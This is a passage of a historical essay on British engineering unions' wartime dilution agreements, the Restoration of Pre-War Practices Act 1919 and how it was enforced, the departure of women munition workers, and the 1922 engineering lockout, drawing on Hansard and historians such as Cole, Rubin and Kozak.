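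The strikes began near Rochdale, where a textile-machinery firm tried to impose dilution on private work before the bill became law. They spread through England's engineering towns during May, without the approval of the union executives and in defiance of the ban on strikes. About 200,000 workers in 48 towns took part. The government arrested several of the leaders and the men went back to work, but opposition to the clause continued. On 15 August Churchill, who had become Minister of Munitions in July, announced that he proposed to drop it, according to a cable in the Evening Post's *Munitions Bill* (1917).

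Dilution stayed limited to war work, at least in law, because workers held a large illegal strike when the government badly needed munitions.

### Craftsmen on lower pay than dilutees

The rules on pay had an effect few people had expected in 1915. Dilutees who repeated one operation all day became very fast at it, and because of the employers' promise on piece prices, their earnings rose with output. The toolmakers who made the gauges and the setters who adjusted the machines usually worked for a fixed wage because nobody could count their output in pieces.

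By 1917 many craftsmen were aggrieved that they earned less than people they had trained, because they had accepted dilution on the understanding that it would not lower their position. In an invented example, a firm pays twopence for each fuse part. A beginner who finishes 240 in a week earns £2. After some months the same worker finishes 480 a week and earns £4, while a toolmaker at the firm still gets £3.

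Munitions workers could not easily move to better-paid work either. Under the 1915 Act, a worker who left without a certificate from his employer or a tribunal could not take another munitions job for six weeks. The government decided in the summer of 1917 to abolish these leaving certificates, but it worried that skilled men on time wages would then leave work that nobody else could do. A supporter of the new bill told the Lords on 17 August that the minister wanted power to set these men's wages first and would then abolish the certificates, probably in four to six weeks (Hansard, 1917).

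The bill became law on 21 August, without the private-work clause. In October Churchill used the new power to give skilled engineers on time wages a bonus of 12½ per cent. Other workers immediately asked for the same. Within a few months the government had extended the bonus to less skilled men on time wages and given pieceworkers a smaller one, partly undoing the correction. Strikes on war work remained illegal, although many workers thought the ban had ended along with the certificates. Fyfe called this an "erroneous and mischievous view" in the 1918 edition of his handbook.

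### Requests for a firmer pledge

As dilution spread, the unions and their allies in Parliament kept bringing up the guarantee. It was weakest outside the controlled establishments. In 1915 and 1916, unions in cotton, hosiery, printing, woodworking, pottery and other trades had made their own agreements to admit women to men's work for the length of the war, often at conferences that Home Office factory inspectors had helped to arrange. The Munitions Acts did not oblige employers to honour these agreements. The labour movement published a pamphlet, *The restoration of trade union conditions* (1917), recommending ways to enforce restoration in cases that the Acts did not cover.

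In the spring of 1918 a German offensive forced the government to look for more recruits, and a new Military Service Bill threatened to take more skilled men out of the workshops. On 15 April the Liberal MP Arnold Rowntree asked the prime minister whether, given the bill's effect on dilution, he would amend the Munitions Acts to give "full statutory effect" to the restoration pledges. Anderson had asked much the same in March. Frederick Kellaway, for the Ministry of Munitions, referred Rowntree to the reply Anderson had received and said he was "not yet in a position to add to that reply" (Hansard, 1918). Ministers still had no bill to offer three years after the Treasury conference and seven months before the Armistice.

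## Why did Parliament legislate in 1919, and what did the Act require?

While ministers put off a decision, others argued over whether the old rules should come back at all. In January 1917 *The Times* printed a series of unsigned articles on the question, which soon reappeared as a book under Sidney Webb's name. Webb accepted that the nation had promised the unions restoration, but he thought literal restoration was impossible and that the nation would have to choose between a sham restoration and a new settlement.

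### Webb's offer

Webb believed that the factories had changed too much to go back. In a passage reprinted in the Socialist Standard's *Pledges and Pie Crust*, he wrote that employers in one industry after another were reporting higher productivity and profits, and were convinced that "any reversion to the old state of things would be disastrous". He therefore proposed a buy-out, in which workers give up a right of reversion in return for pay, security or some other benefit. His "New Industrial Charter" would have covered the whole country.

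The charter offered the unions three things:

- The government would prevent unemployment by moving public works and orders from good years to bad ones, so that the nation's total wage bill stayed roughly level over each decade.
- Official boards would protect standard rates of pay. Pieceworkers without a standard price list would get at least time and a quarter or time and a third every week.
- Industry would have a "constitution", running from the shop steward up to a national council for each trade.

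In return, workers would stop limiting their output, and employers could put anybody on any job, with any machine or process, provided they paid the standard rate for the work. This was close to the policy ASE delegates had voted down at Carlisle in 1897. One clear advantage over restoration was that women and labourers could keep their new jobs.

The Spectator, reviewing Webb's book *The restoration of trade union conditions*, thought the plan deserved attention but found Webb too suspicious of officials, whom he expected to trick labour with a sham. The Socialist Standard, a Marxist paper, thought him far too trusting of employers. It argued that spreading public orders evenly would only spread unemployment evenly, and that faster work would finish the orders sooner. It also saw a trap in the piecework guarantee. Suppose a man's time wage is 40 shillings and he earns 50 on piecework by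 working as fast as he can. The firm now knows how much he can produce, so it puts him back on time wages and, since he has promised not to limit his output, gets the same work for 40.

### Cole's answer

Cole (1918), in *Self-Government in Industry*, replied directly to Webb. He argued that under the bargain of 1915 the unions had let their property to the government rent-free, and were entitled to "the reversion when the war is over". In his view, the government would therefore enter any new negotiation as the unions' debtor.

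Cole found that people who called restoration "impossible" were making two different claims. One was that firms had installed new plant and subdivided work in ways they could hardly undo. He granted this, and thought that the war had brought perhaps twenty or thirty years of change in two. But these changes did not prevent most of the customs from being restored, since a limit on overtime, for instance, does not depend on the type of lathe. The other claim was that British industry could not compete abroad unless wartime output continued. Even if that were true, he argued, it would only make restoration undesirable to some people, not impossible.

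He was willing to discuss giving up particular rules, as exceptions to a general restoration. An employer who wanted a rule removed would have to show that wages would rise and stay up, that the men affected would be less likely to lose their jobs, and that the union would be no weaker in later bargaining. Webb's charter dealt with wages and unemployment, but it could hardly meet the last condition, because control over who did which job was a large part of a craft union's bargaining strength.

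The two men also differed over the order of events. Under Webb's plan, the unions would give up their rules for good and then rely on the government to prevent unemployment. If the government failed, they would have little left to bargain with. Under Cole's plan, a rule would be back in force before anyone made an offer for it, and the union could refuse. Webb's plan was better timed, though. The unions could probably get the most for their claim while the government still needed shells, and Cole himself expected the war to weaken labour for a while.

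The unions might also have been unable to deliver their side of the charter. Cole pointed out that their rulebooks contained almost nothing about limiting output. Where men did hold back, they did so by an unwritten understanding within one workshop, usually because the firm habitually cut piece prices. No national agreement could end that practice without the men's consent.

### Output and foreign competition

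The economic argument came up again when the Commons debated a restoration bill on 2 June 1919. Horne, the Minister of Labour, introduced the bill but also explained why Britain needed high output. He said the country had sold many of its foreign securities, lost shipping business to rivals and run up foreign debts of £1,500 million, so it would have to export more to pay for its food and raw materials. James Seddon, one of the union representatives at the Treasury in 1915, supported the bill but thought that restoring the old practices in full would be "disastrous" when American and Japanese competitors were already gaining ground.

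John Remer, an employer, said that one large motor manufacturer was turning out 25 wagons a week instead of 50 because of restricted output. The bill was not yet law, so his example is little evidence of its likely effect. If the men were holding back, they were doing so without the legislation, much as Cole would have predicted.

Labour members blamed low output on the way employers ran their works. James Wignall, a union official for thirty years, described a tinplate worker who made 30 boxes in eight hours in South Wales and 80 in the United States. The machines were of the same type, but the American employer ran his at about 21 revolutions a minute and the Welsh employer at about seven. James O'Grady had worked in a factory where he had to go down four flights of stairs for his timber, and lost three days on every ten-day job. These too were anecdotes from partisan speakers, but they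 describe delays that craft rules had not caused.

The bill's main clause covered any "rule, practice or custom" that the war had displaced, with no exception for those that slowed production. Horne nevertheless assured the House that the bill would not mean a return to customs that had impeded output. This seems to have been a hope about how the unions would use their rights, since he added that he was sure Labour members did not intend to put the clock back.

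### Workers outside the bargain

The Labour MP J. R. Clynes warned that only the organised employers and the unions that had negotiated the bill had agreed to it. Hundreds of thousands of men and women belonged to neither group. Labour had long demanded a right to work, and Clynes argued that this should include a labourer's right to move up to better work, which the craft rules had often denied.

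Edward Wood, a Conservative, said that in July 1918 the trades affected by the bill had employed 792,000 women, of whom 450,000 were directly replacing men. On these figures, Parliament was being asked to shut out some 340,000 women who were not directly competing with men. Wood had received the numbers from somebody else and qualified them with the words "if accurate". They also do not show how many women would be dismissed, because the bill would affect a woman's job only if a pre-war practice, in her own works or a comparable one, had reserved that job for somebody else.

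Horne replied that no woman would lose a position she had held before the war, and that employers would have to keep to the old customs for only twelve months. The Liberal Francis Acland was not reassured, because he thought a rule would be hard to change once it had Parliament's authority and had been in force for a year. Captain Charles Loseby, speaking at the request of a large women's organisation, said that women accepted the pledge and wanted the House to examine how far it really went. He said that unless the bill was amended, they would be "stampeded out of industry".

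Earlier in the debate, O'Grady had told the House that no women's trade union organisation had proposed an amendment (Hansard). The general workers' unions had many dilutees among their members but would support the bill out of loyalty to the skilled men. They had, however, attached a condition. Jack Jones, who had helped negotiate the bill on their behalf, told the Commons in July that the skilled unions had undertaken to settle any difficulties by negotiation. He said his members would not let themselves be "squeezed out of industry". There was less agreement outside the unions. Rubin's *Law as a Bargaining Weapon* (1989) mentions a delegation from the Women's Freedom League to the Ministry of Labour.

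When the bill came back to the House on 25 July, Colonel Lambert Ward had proposed an amendment that no woman should be disqualified by her sex from work she was qualified to do. According to Hansard (1919), the Speaker thought this would negate the whole bill. Some unions had excluded women by rule before the war, so Parliament could not both restore their practices and forbid the exclusion. An amendment to protect discharged soldiers also failed.

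### From Caxton Hall to royal assent

On 28 October 1918, two weeks before the Armistice, the government still had no announcement to make. Addison, by then Minister of Reconstruction, told MPs only that a bill was under consideration. Rowntree replied that the question was "at the basis of reconstruction" and that the government's indecision was making workers doubtful (Hansard, 1918).

Soon after the fighting stopped on 11 November, Lloyd George, now prime minister, and the foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, spoke to unions and employers at Caxton Hall in London. They explicitly repeated the pledge that the practices the unions had given up would return as soon as possible. Candidates of different parties made the same promise at the general election in December.

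The government left the terms of the bill to a joint committee with one panel of employers and another of trade unionists. The employers asked for their pre-war customs to be restored too. The unions asked when anyone had promised the employers this, and said they had no mandate to discuss it, according to a *New Statesman* report that Rubin quotes. In February 1919 George Wardle told the Commons that the two sides had met often and hoped to make agreed recommendations soon (Hansard). Horne presented the bill on 15 April (Hansard, *Restoration of Pre-War Practices (No. 2) Bill*, 1919).

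On 1 May two MPs asked which rules the bill would restore. Horne replied that "the records are enormous" and promised only a general indication (Hansard, 1919). The House approved the bill in principle without a vote in June and passed it on 25 July. Hansard's index entry for the *Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act* dates the royal assent to 15 August 1919, nine months after the Armistice. Clynes complained that the delay had aroused suspicion and disrupted trade. O'Grady defended the government and attributed the delay to talks between the employers and the skilled men.

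The employers' panel accepted the bill, and O'Grady said that Sir Allan Smith of the Engineering Employers' Federation thought rejecting it would be a grave step. Cole wrote in a later book, cited by Rubin, that the unions' wartime campaign had persuaded employers to take the "line of least resistance". The bill's terms probably made this easier, because employers would have to put up with the old rules for only a year, after which they could again claim the powers they had won in 1898.

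### Why a custom needed a statute

The Unionist MP Ronald McNeill interrupted Horne's opening speech in June to ask why Parliament needed a bill to restore the old practices, when they had not rested on legislation before the war.

Horne answered that the government had pledged itself to restoration and could compel it only by an Act of Parliament. He added that private arrangement might reopen the controversies of the past half-century. Clynes said more bluntly that the unions had demanded a legal pledge because they could not trust the employers to give back what they had received. He would have preferred a voluntary agreement, since British trade unionism had always relied on voluntary effort, but he thought legislation was now unavoidable.

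Both answers assumed that the craftsmen could no longer protect their rules by deterrence alone. By 1919 employers already had dilutees on the machines, and the men would have had to strike to remove them. The Munitions Act already required employers to restore the rules, but only in controlled establishments.

Under the new law, the craft rule in each works was whatever the practice had been before the war. The law did not write these rules down, so somebody would have to prove what the practice had been. Sir George Croydon Marks, one of the MPs who had toured the country persuading trade unionists to give up their practices, wanted joint committees to establish the custom of each shop before anybody could prosecute. He said committees in some of the larger works had already begun making their own records.

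### The duty to restore

The Commons passed the main clause without amendment on 25 July. It gave the owner of an establishment two months from the passing of the Act to "restore or permit the restoration of" any trade practice that had been departed from "during and in consequence of the present War". The owner then had to maintain the practice, or permit it to continue, for one year.

This wording dealt with several weaknesses of the 1915 Act. The two months ran from the passing of the new Act, so it no longer mattered when the war legally ended. The baseline was practice before the war, whenever the firm had come under control. And the year of maintenance began only when the employer actually restored the practice, so he could not use it up by stalling:

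| Practice restored | Duty to maintain it ended |
|---|---|
| 1 May 1919, before the Act | 15 August 1920 |
| 1 September 1919 | 1 September 1920 |
| 15 October 1919, the deadline | 15 October 1920 |
| 1 March 1920, after a conviction | 1 March 1921 |

The words "in consequence of" left room for dispute, because an employer could argue that he had changed a practice for commercial reasons and would have done so without a war. The clause also ended by stating that nothing else in it would prejudice either side's position after the war, much like the saving sentence in the 1915 schedule.

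Some works had opened during the war or taken up a new line of business, so they had no pre-war practice of their own to restore. The Act required them to introduce the practices of other establishments that had carried on the same industry before the war in "circumstances most nearly analogous". Horne told the House that this meant similar establishments "in their vicinity", but the clause had no geographical limit. If the closest equivalent of a new works in Coventry was in Manchester, the Manchester practice would apply.

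The ASE's agreement of March 1915 had used almost the same phrase to settle who operated a newly invented machine, but the Act used it to compare workshops. Philip Lloyd-Greame, a Conservative, said in July that he presumed the words referred to the circumstances of the establishment, not those of a particular new kind of work, and nobody corrected him. An engineer displaced by a new type of lathe in an old works therefore still had no clause written for his case.

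**Establishments covered.** *Labour Supply and Regulation* (Wolfe, 1923) prints much of the enacted text. The Act applied wherever munitions work had gone on during the war, whether or not the government had controlled the works. It also covered establishments that had changed a practice because of the March 1915 agreements or under "any other agreement in writing", a category Horne had not mentioned in his June summary. This could include industries such as cotton and pottery, where unions had made their own wartime bargains, but an unwritten understanding outside munitions work was not enough. A separate section dealt with government establishments. Rubin found that Ministry of Labour officials spent much of their time considering whether the Act covered trades as remote from engineering as banking, hotels and the London buses.

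### Bringing a case

Complaints under the Act went to the local munitions tribunal. In Wolfe's text, the Act kept the tribunals for as long as they were needed to carry it out and transferred powers over them from the Minister of Munitions to the Minister of Labour.

Before bringing a case, the complainant had to give the employer a week's notice naming the practice to be restored. Horne explained that if the practice was not in the record of departures, the notice also had to specify any agreement that had temporarily suspended it. A union could therefore still bring a case over a change the employer had failed to record, but it had to find out more first.

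Thomas Inskip, a Conservative barrister, noticed that the bill let individual workers bring proceedings, whereas the version originally agreed had seemed to let only unions do so. He worried that one stubborn man might force the return of a restriction his workmates no longer wanted.

An employer who failed to comply could be fined up to £25 for each day the failure continued, so two days could cost him as much as the £50 maximum under the 1915 Act. Joseph Kenworthy still thought the fine too small to deter a large company, or a federation whose members agreed to support one another. He suggested £100, which could be reduced for small firms. If dilution saved a firm about £1 a week per worker, as Muir had told Lloyd George in 1915, a works with 200 dilutees under one suspended practice would save about £200 a week, while the fine would be at most £175.

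If an employer had failed to comply because of a "genuine and reasonable doubt" about the practice or the meaning of his duty, the tribunal could make an order declaring the correct interpretation instead of fining him. The order bound the parties to the case, and the Ministry of Labour kept a copy. This alternative applied only to the duty to introduce analogous practices in new workshops or new lines of business, so an employer who was honestly mistaken about the old custom of his own works could not ask for a declaration.

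### New industries

The rule about analogous workshops alarmed advocates for women. Acland feared that a tribunal would compare an industry women had built up during the war with an older one that excluded them, and exclude them from both. Lloyd George had promised otherwise in a letter to the president of the Women's Industrial League, which Loseby read to the House: "The Government has never agreed that new industries come under the Treasury agreement."

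A ministry spokesman had told the committee that nothing in the bill concerned new industries. In July the Conservative Walter Guinness moved to write this into the bill, with an amendment to exclude any industry not "already established and organised" in Britain before the war. He pointed out that a court could not take account of ministers' speeches, and he suspected that the unions read the bill more widely than the government did. He said the amendment would also protect ex-soldiers working as dilutees.

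Horne called the amendment unnecessary because the clause dealt with new shops in old trades and old shops that had taken up munitions, and would not interfere with conditions in any new industry. He added that lawyers would argue endlessly over what "established" and "organised" meant. The Speaker accepted Horne's argument and ruled the amendment out of order. When Colonel James Greig asked for a specific defence for employers in new industries, the Speaker told him that they could say, "This Bill does not apply to me."

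The exclusion therefore rested on what ministers had said and on the Act's references to industries carried on "before the War". The main clause did not define a new industry. A firm might, for example, have begun in 1916 to make an electrical part that Britain had previously imported. The employer would have argued that the industry was new to the country. The ASE would have argued that the women were turning and milling metal, which was already engineering work in 1914. Horne's statement settled the principle, but a tribunal could not have used it to decide which side was right.

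### An Act to bargain with

Several of the bill's supporters hoped nobody would need it for long. Seddon wanted it to become "a dead letter very soon", because he thought women were in industry to stay and the old rules would handicap British trade. O'Grady hoped for the same, for the sake of the dilutees in his own unions. He wanted employers, skilled men, general workers and women's organisations to meet once the bill had passed and soften its effects. Horne himself described the bill as a preliminary to negotiations.

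Under the Act, an employer had a good defence if an agreement authorised what he was doing. He, or an employers' association to which he belonged, had to be a party to it, so a single national agreement could release every firm in the Engineering Employers' Federation. According to the text in Wolfe, the other party had to be the union "whose custom it was before the war to maintain the trade practice", or a federation that included that union. This was stricter than Inskip's description in June, which referred only to a union to which the workman belonged.

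This was much closer to Cole's order of events than to Webb's. The rules would come back by default, and employers who wanted to remove one would have to make an offer to the union that had maintained it. Only that union could accept. The women and labourers who had worked since 1915 on a lathe that the ASE had reserved for turners could neither waive the rule nor veto a deal, so O'Grady's hopes for them depended on what the ASE would agree to.

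## How far were the old practices restored, and for how long?

By the end of 1920 most of the women who had taken over craftsmen's work in engineering had left it, and the unions had prosecuted very few employers. But the engineers had also asked for their old rules back, and the women could leave without employers restoring those rules. An employer who did restore them could still keep new machines that the rules did not cover. A union that recovered its rules in 1919 might also be unable to defend them once the Act's guarantee ran out.

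### The dilutees leave

Discharges began before the war was over. Early in 1918 some filling factories ran short of materials, and the Ministry of Munitions reduced night work and overtime. Kozak reports in *Women Munition Workers During the First World War* that about 18,000 women had lost their jobs by mid-March. Dismissals came much faster after the Armistice. An aircraft factory at Aintree, in Liverpool, dismissed 8,000 women, and the Georgetown filling factory in the west of Scotland dismissed 15,000. The government kept Woolwich Arsenal as a permanent munitions works, and some women stayed on to repair guns, but the number of women there fell from 24,360 before the Armistice to about 9,000 in February 1919 and 2,000 in March 1920.

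According to Baillie, Glasgow's labour exchanges had 26,500 women on their registers in the last week of February 1919, more than twice the number of men. A month later they had 30,700, and the Act did not become law until August. Most of these women had lost their jobs because the government no longer needed shells, and they would have lost them without any promise to the unions.

The promise did affect what the women could do next. Stephenson Kent, the official in charge of civilian demobilisation, wrote in 1918 that because of "the existing deadlock in respect of the war pledges" the women munition workers "must all sooner or later be dismissed". They would have to find work in the trades that had been women's before the war. That October the government ended its wartime industrial training for women, and its courses from April 1919 covered only work that women had done before 1914, including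 domestic service. In the first half of 1920, domestic service made up about two thirds of the vacancies that the exchanges filled for women. Kozak points out that the men had agreed to dilution on an assurance of reinstatement, while the women had received no guarantee.

Some women left willingly. In their history of Clyde industry in the war, which Baillie quotes, the economists W. R. Scott and J. Cunnison described many of them going quietly home while the men returned to jobs that their female relatives had "kept warm".

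All these figures count only women. A labourer who had moved up to a turner's lathe, or a boy who had done a craftsman's work for three years without serving an apprenticeship, could go back to labouring without being counted. There is much less evidence about male dilutees.

Over a longer period, women's share of the metal trades rose. Kozak brings together figures from several official sources:

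| Year | Trades covered | Women's share of the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | Metal trades, without extraction and foundry work | 6 per cent |
| 1911 | Metals and allied products (census) | 7.6 per cent |
| 1921 | Metals and allied products (census) | A little over 11 per cent |
| 1924 | Motor vehicles and cycles | 12.1 per cent |
| 1924 | Electrical engineering and scientific instruments | 27.1 per cent |
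| 1928 | Metal trades, without extraction and foundry work | 13 per cent |

The figures for 1907 and 1928 are the safest to compare because they cover the same trades. The 1921 census grouped workers in a new way and included no comparison with 1911, so the statistician A. L. Bowley had to estimate one.

The doubling in twenty years does not mean that dilution had become permanent. A Home Office study of 1929 found that employers had not generally kept women on the "classes of work for which they were specially recruited" during the war. In 1928 women assembled and polished parts, made light cores for castings, welded, and ran repetition machines such as the capstan lathe. They were still shut out of skilled and heavy work. Kozak concludes that the growth continued a pre-war trend and had little to do with the semi-skilled jobs women had learned in the war. Most of it probably came from firms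 and products that had hardly existed in 1914, so turners could not claim that women there had taken their jobs.

### A pump that women went on making

Scott and Cunnison judged that Clyde employers showed "little inclination" to keep their women workers. William Beardmore and Company, whose stewards had briefly shared control of dilution in 1916, was a partial exception. Its East Hope Street works kept women making the Hamworthy pump, a fairly simple product that could easily be made in separate operations.

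The ASE's district committee objected to women making the pump, which it said was work for skilled men. The firm threatened to stop production and close the works. The ASE's own members, who set the tools for the women, would have lost their jobs, and the committee backed down. According to Baillie, the women were still making the pump in 1920 and the union was no closer to removing them.

All this happened while the Act was in force. A tribunal could have fined Beardmore's if the union had proved a pre-war practice, but it could not have made the firm go on producing pumps. The setters also had an interest in keeping dilution, because their work had come to depend on the women's. Elsewhere in the company, small groups of women made artificial limbs and prepared the linings of airship gas bags. The men did not object to that work, which was unskilled and looked temporary.

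### Complaints, convictions and appeals

Kozak describes the return of the trade practices as relatively smooth. Many employers had begun restoring them before the Act passed, and very few later faced prosecution. Scott and Cunnison counted 25 complaints on the Clyde, a figure cited in Rubin's *Law as a Bargaining Weapon*. The district had about 300 controlled engineering and shipyard establishments in 1916, so there was roughly one complaint for every twelve establishments.

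A low number of complaints could mean that employers had complied, but it could equally mean that they had settled during the week's notice a complainant had to give, or that unions saw no point in going to law against a firm like Beardmore's.

An early conviction under the Act embarrassed the government. In February 1920 Viscount Curzon asked the prime minister whether he knew that an employer had been fined for employing disabled ex-servicemen at wages above the union's district rate. Horne, replying for the government, did not dispute the facts. According to Hansard (1920), he said that ministers could not propose changing an Act that fulfilled their own pledges, but hoped the unions would not take the same attitude towards other disabled men. If Curzon's account was right, the employer was fined because of who did the job, and paying the newcomers more than the craftsmen's rate was no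 defence. Restricting who could do the work, whatever the wage, was the stricter of the two policies that had divided the engineers since 1897.

Taylor, the ASE's Yorkshire district delegate, brought the best-documented case, against Smith, Barker and Willson Ltd. The union won only after an appeal, heard on 20 and 27 February 1920, in which the judge, Roche, sent the case back to the local tribunal. The tribunal then fined the firm £50, equal to two days at the Act's maximum rate of £25 a day.

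The complainant in Bates v Bentley Engineering Co. Ltd. was the ASE's delegate for the Midlands. The case reached the appeal tribunal on 23 July 1920, less than three months before most employers' duty to maintain restored practices would end. In both of these appeals the complainant was a union official, not the lone workman Thomas Inskip had worried about, so the ASE was probably choosing which disputes to litigate.

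Lord Sands's judgment in a Scottish appeal went so badly for the unions that it troubled officials at the Ministry of Labour. Horace Wilson, a senior official, noted that it was "likely to cause some feeling on the part of the unions". Sir David Shackleton, the ministry's permanent secretary and a former union leader, thought the unions had some justification. He wrote that the decision "certainly is not in harmony with the promises which were made" to get them to relax their rules.

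Shackleton's comment suggests that the judgment depended on the wording of the Act, which was narrower than the assurances of 1915. The workers were unlikely to see the difference as a legal one. James Prentice, a union official, told a tribunal that the men could not follow "the subtle legal questions" that the Act's phrasing raised. To him, it looked as though the pledge was being broken.

Rubin treats a case from outside engineering as typical of the contested ones. The Amalgamated Society of Woodcutting Machinists accused a Glasgow packing-box maker of continuing to employ women after the war, contrary to pre-war practice. The issue was the direct substitution of women for men, uncomplicated by any new machine or industry. The case was before the tribunal by December 1920, and the employer won in February 1921, eighteen months after the Act passed.

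These cases give little reason to think that employers complied out of fear of the tribunals. A union needed a determined official, and sometimes an appeal, to win a modest fine, and it could lose even a case that seemed simple.

### What became of the machines

The Act did not require firms to give up machinery, and for a time the end of the war did more than any law to reverse wartime methods. A Ministry of Munitions engineer said the machines women had run in Glasgow's projectile factories would be "more or less useless for civil purposes". A lathe set up for one size of shell is productive only while there is demand for thousands of shells. A works that makes a few marine engines of different designs needs men who can read each drawing and set up a general-purpose machine.

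In a later book that Kozak cites, Cole argued that restoration went so easily partly because mass production with unskilled labour did not suit the work employers had immediately after the war, and partly because employers were eager to resume peacetime production without another upheaval. On this account, craftsmen returned to many lathes because employers had skilled work for them again.

The methods were later used again to make other products. The capstan lathe spread through the light metal trades during the 1920s, and piecework, which many craftsmen had resisted, became the usual way to pay engineers. Hart and Roberts (2025), in *The Rises and Falls of Piecework-Timework Pay Differentials*, analysed the payroll returns of firms in the Engineering Employers' Federation. Between 1926, when the figures start, and 1965, pieceworkers always made up at least 55 per cent of the adult workforce,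 and averaged 66 per cent.

A firm that paid by the piece after the war had not necessarily failed to restore its pre-war practice, because the settlement of 1898 had already allowed every federated firm to use piecework.

### Why employers went along

Some officials had expected employers to resist restoring the old practices. According to Kozak, the government's Engineering Industries Committee reported in 1917 that most employers would "be anxious to continue to employ female labour on lighter repetition work". Kellaway, of the Ministry of Munitions, said in 1918 that the women had "come to stay".

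Historians disagree about why so many employers accepted the restoration of the old practices. In Cole's view, employers chose the easiest course and lost little by it. Rubin cites two later historians, Jonathan Zeitlin and Charles More, as making a similar point. In this interpretation, employers made a business decision that happened to coincide with what the unions wanted.

W. J. Reader, who wrote the history of the Glasgow engineering firm Weir's, thought the employers had given up a great deal. The wartime mass-production lines had worn out, and employers preferred the old arrangements to fighting skilled men over new lines. Reader called the result "a kind of Ludditism in engineering", in which a whole industry deliberately put itself at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

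In both accounts, employers avoided a confrontation. The accounts differ on whether mass production would have been profitable in 1919 if the unions had allowed it. The evidence from the Clyde mostly supports Cole, since shell machinery had little civilian use and much of the district's heavy engineering work was varied. Beardmore's pump also supports him, because it suited divided labour and the firm kept its women workers and faced down the ASE to make it. The men's militancy was therefore not an absolute obstacle. But Beardmore's was a large company that could afford to close one works. A smaller firm might have found the old rules cheaper than a strike, as Reader supposed.

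Rubin argues that the law gave the unions something to bargain with. Since an agreement with the union was a defence, a threat of prosecution could push an employer to negotiate, and a successful threat would never appear among the tribunal cases. This fits the design of the Act and the small number of prosecutions, but it is difficult to test because the records look much the same whether an employer settled quietly or had no wish to keep his dilutees.

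The unions' general strength probably mattered more than the Act's penalties. The share of eligible workers in a union nearly doubled between 1913 and 1920, to a level Britain did not reach again until 1950, according to 1914-1918-online's *Labour, Labour Movements, Trade Unions and Strikes (Great Britain and Ireland)*. In April 1918 Ministry of Munitions officials advised Lloyd George that even if honour allowed him to break the pledges, "expediency would not", and mentioned the danger of a general strike.

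The end of munitions orders and the return of the soldiers can account for most of the dilutees' departures. Union strength helps to explain why the government passed the Act and why few employers openly defied it. The Act itself mattered most where an employer still wanted to keep his dilutees after 1919, and the known results in those cases were mixed. Smith, Barker and Willson paid a fine, the box makers won, and Beardmore's carried on.

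### The guarantee runs out

Horne told the Commons in February 1920 that, generally speaking, the Act's penalties would no longer operate in practice after October. The engineers' guaranteed year largely coincided with the short post-war boom, when the demand for labour would have given them some protection anyway. The economy turned down during 1920, and by 4 February 1921, 135,737 workers in engineering and ironfounding were wholly unemployed and 35,675 were on short time, according to Hansard (1921).

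The ASE had by then merged with several smaller unions to form the Amalgamated Engineering Union (AEU). In November 1921 the employers' federation and the union's leaders drew up a memorandum on overtime and managers' powers. The members rejected it in a ballot, and on 13 March 1922 the federation locked them out. The Spectator (1922) put the union's membership at 400,000 and estimated that the lockout had idled 250,000 skilled engineers. Many of the other members were already out of work or had jobs with firms outside the federation.

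The employers said the real issue was not overtime but the unions' refusal to recognise an employer's right to "exercise managerial functions" without the workers' consent. A speaker who put the union's case in the Commons on 20 March said that the union did not question that right, but wanted both sides to have a say in what their agreements meant (Hansard, 1922). The employment of unskilled labour was again among the points in dispute, two and a half years after Parliament had ordered employers to restore the old rules on it.

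Late in March, 47 other engineering unions voted by 164,000 to 49,000 against the employers' terms, although their executives accepted in principle "the right of the employers to manage their own works", as The Spectator (1922) reported. On 3 May the employers locked out these unions' members too. A week later a court of inquiry recommended that employers consult the unions before any change in the workshop.

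The employers offered something narrower, which the Ministry of Labour Gazette's *Employment, Wages, Disputes, and Prices in May* (1922) sets out:

- Management would consult the workers beforehand only if a change would cause a general displacement of one class of workers by another in the establishment.
- It would then give at least ten days' notice, unless circumstances were beyond its control, and let the workers or their shop representatives discuss the change.
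- If they did not agree, management would decide, and work would proceed on that basis while the complaint went through the recognised procedure.
- Management would consider finding suitable work in the establishment for those displaced, if practicable.
- If workers later won a claim about pay arising from the change, the decision could be backdated.

In a hypothetical case, a firm wants to replace all the turners in one department with semi-skilled men on capstan lathes. It posts a notice on 1 September. The turners ask for a meeting but fail to persuade the manager, and the semi-skilled men start work on 11 September. The union may still take its complaint to local and then national talks, but the turners have already lost their places, and the firm can use the new arrangement while the talks go on.

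The AEU's executive refused these terms. The other unions balloted on them and accepted by 99,313 votes to 46,881, although the boilermakers and foundry workers stayed out of the agreement. At the end of May, unemployment stood at 16.4 per cent in the unions that reported it. The AEU then put the terms to its own members, and its president, J. T. Brownlie, advised them to accept, stressing that the ten days' notice was an important concession. They accepted by 75,478 votes to 39,423, in a result declared on 13 June. Fewer than 115,000 members had voted, under 30 per cent of the membership The Spectator had given in March.

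The 1915 bargain had also provided for notice and discussion of changes, but those changes were to end with the war. The 1922 terms let an employer permanently replace one class of workers with another.

Wintringham (1923), a left-wing writer, thought the employers had "swept away" a small measure of control over industry that the engineers had won during the war. His view is partisan, but shop stewards had gained a real say in wartime workshops, and the new terms cut it back. It is less clear that the engineers lost rights they had held in 1914, since even then their rules had depended on the strength of each workshop, and after two years of slump few workshops were strong enough to enforce them. *Law as a Bargaining Weapon* traces the lockout's background to the disputes over restoration, which suggests that both sides had treated the Act as one stage in a longer contest.

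### Skilled work up to 1939

The lockout settled who could reorganise a workshop, but skilled work did not disappear. Several data series give some idea of what happened to it before the next war, though none directly measures skilled workers as a share of the engineering workforce.

Apprenticeship survived the war and the defeat of 1922. *General Human Capital and Employment Adjustment in the Great Depression* (2003) calls it "easily the most important source" of general training in the United Kingdom at the start of the depression in 1929–30. The paper uses employers' figures on apprentices and journeymen in eight skilled engineering occupations, across 38 local labour markets, from 1928 to 1938. Employers were therefore still training and employing recognisable craftsmen, though this does not show how many semi-skilled workers worked the machines around them.

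Pay gives another indication. University of Sussex's *Adult male skill differentials, 1880-1950* reproduces a series that compares the wages of unskilled and skilled men:

| Year | Unskilled wage in engineering, as a percentage of the skilled wage |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 58 |
| 1920 | 78.9 |
| 1930 | 71.2 |
| 1940 | 77.2 |

A craftsman's pay advantage over a labourer shrank by about half between 1900 and 1920, recovered somewhat in the 1920s, and narrowed again by 1940. The series has no engineering figure for 1910, so it cannot isolate the effect of the war. Wartime bonuses of the same number of shillings for everybody would have narrowed the gap even if skilled men had remained just as scarce. The comparison also leaves out semi-skilled machine operators, the group that dilution had enlarged most.

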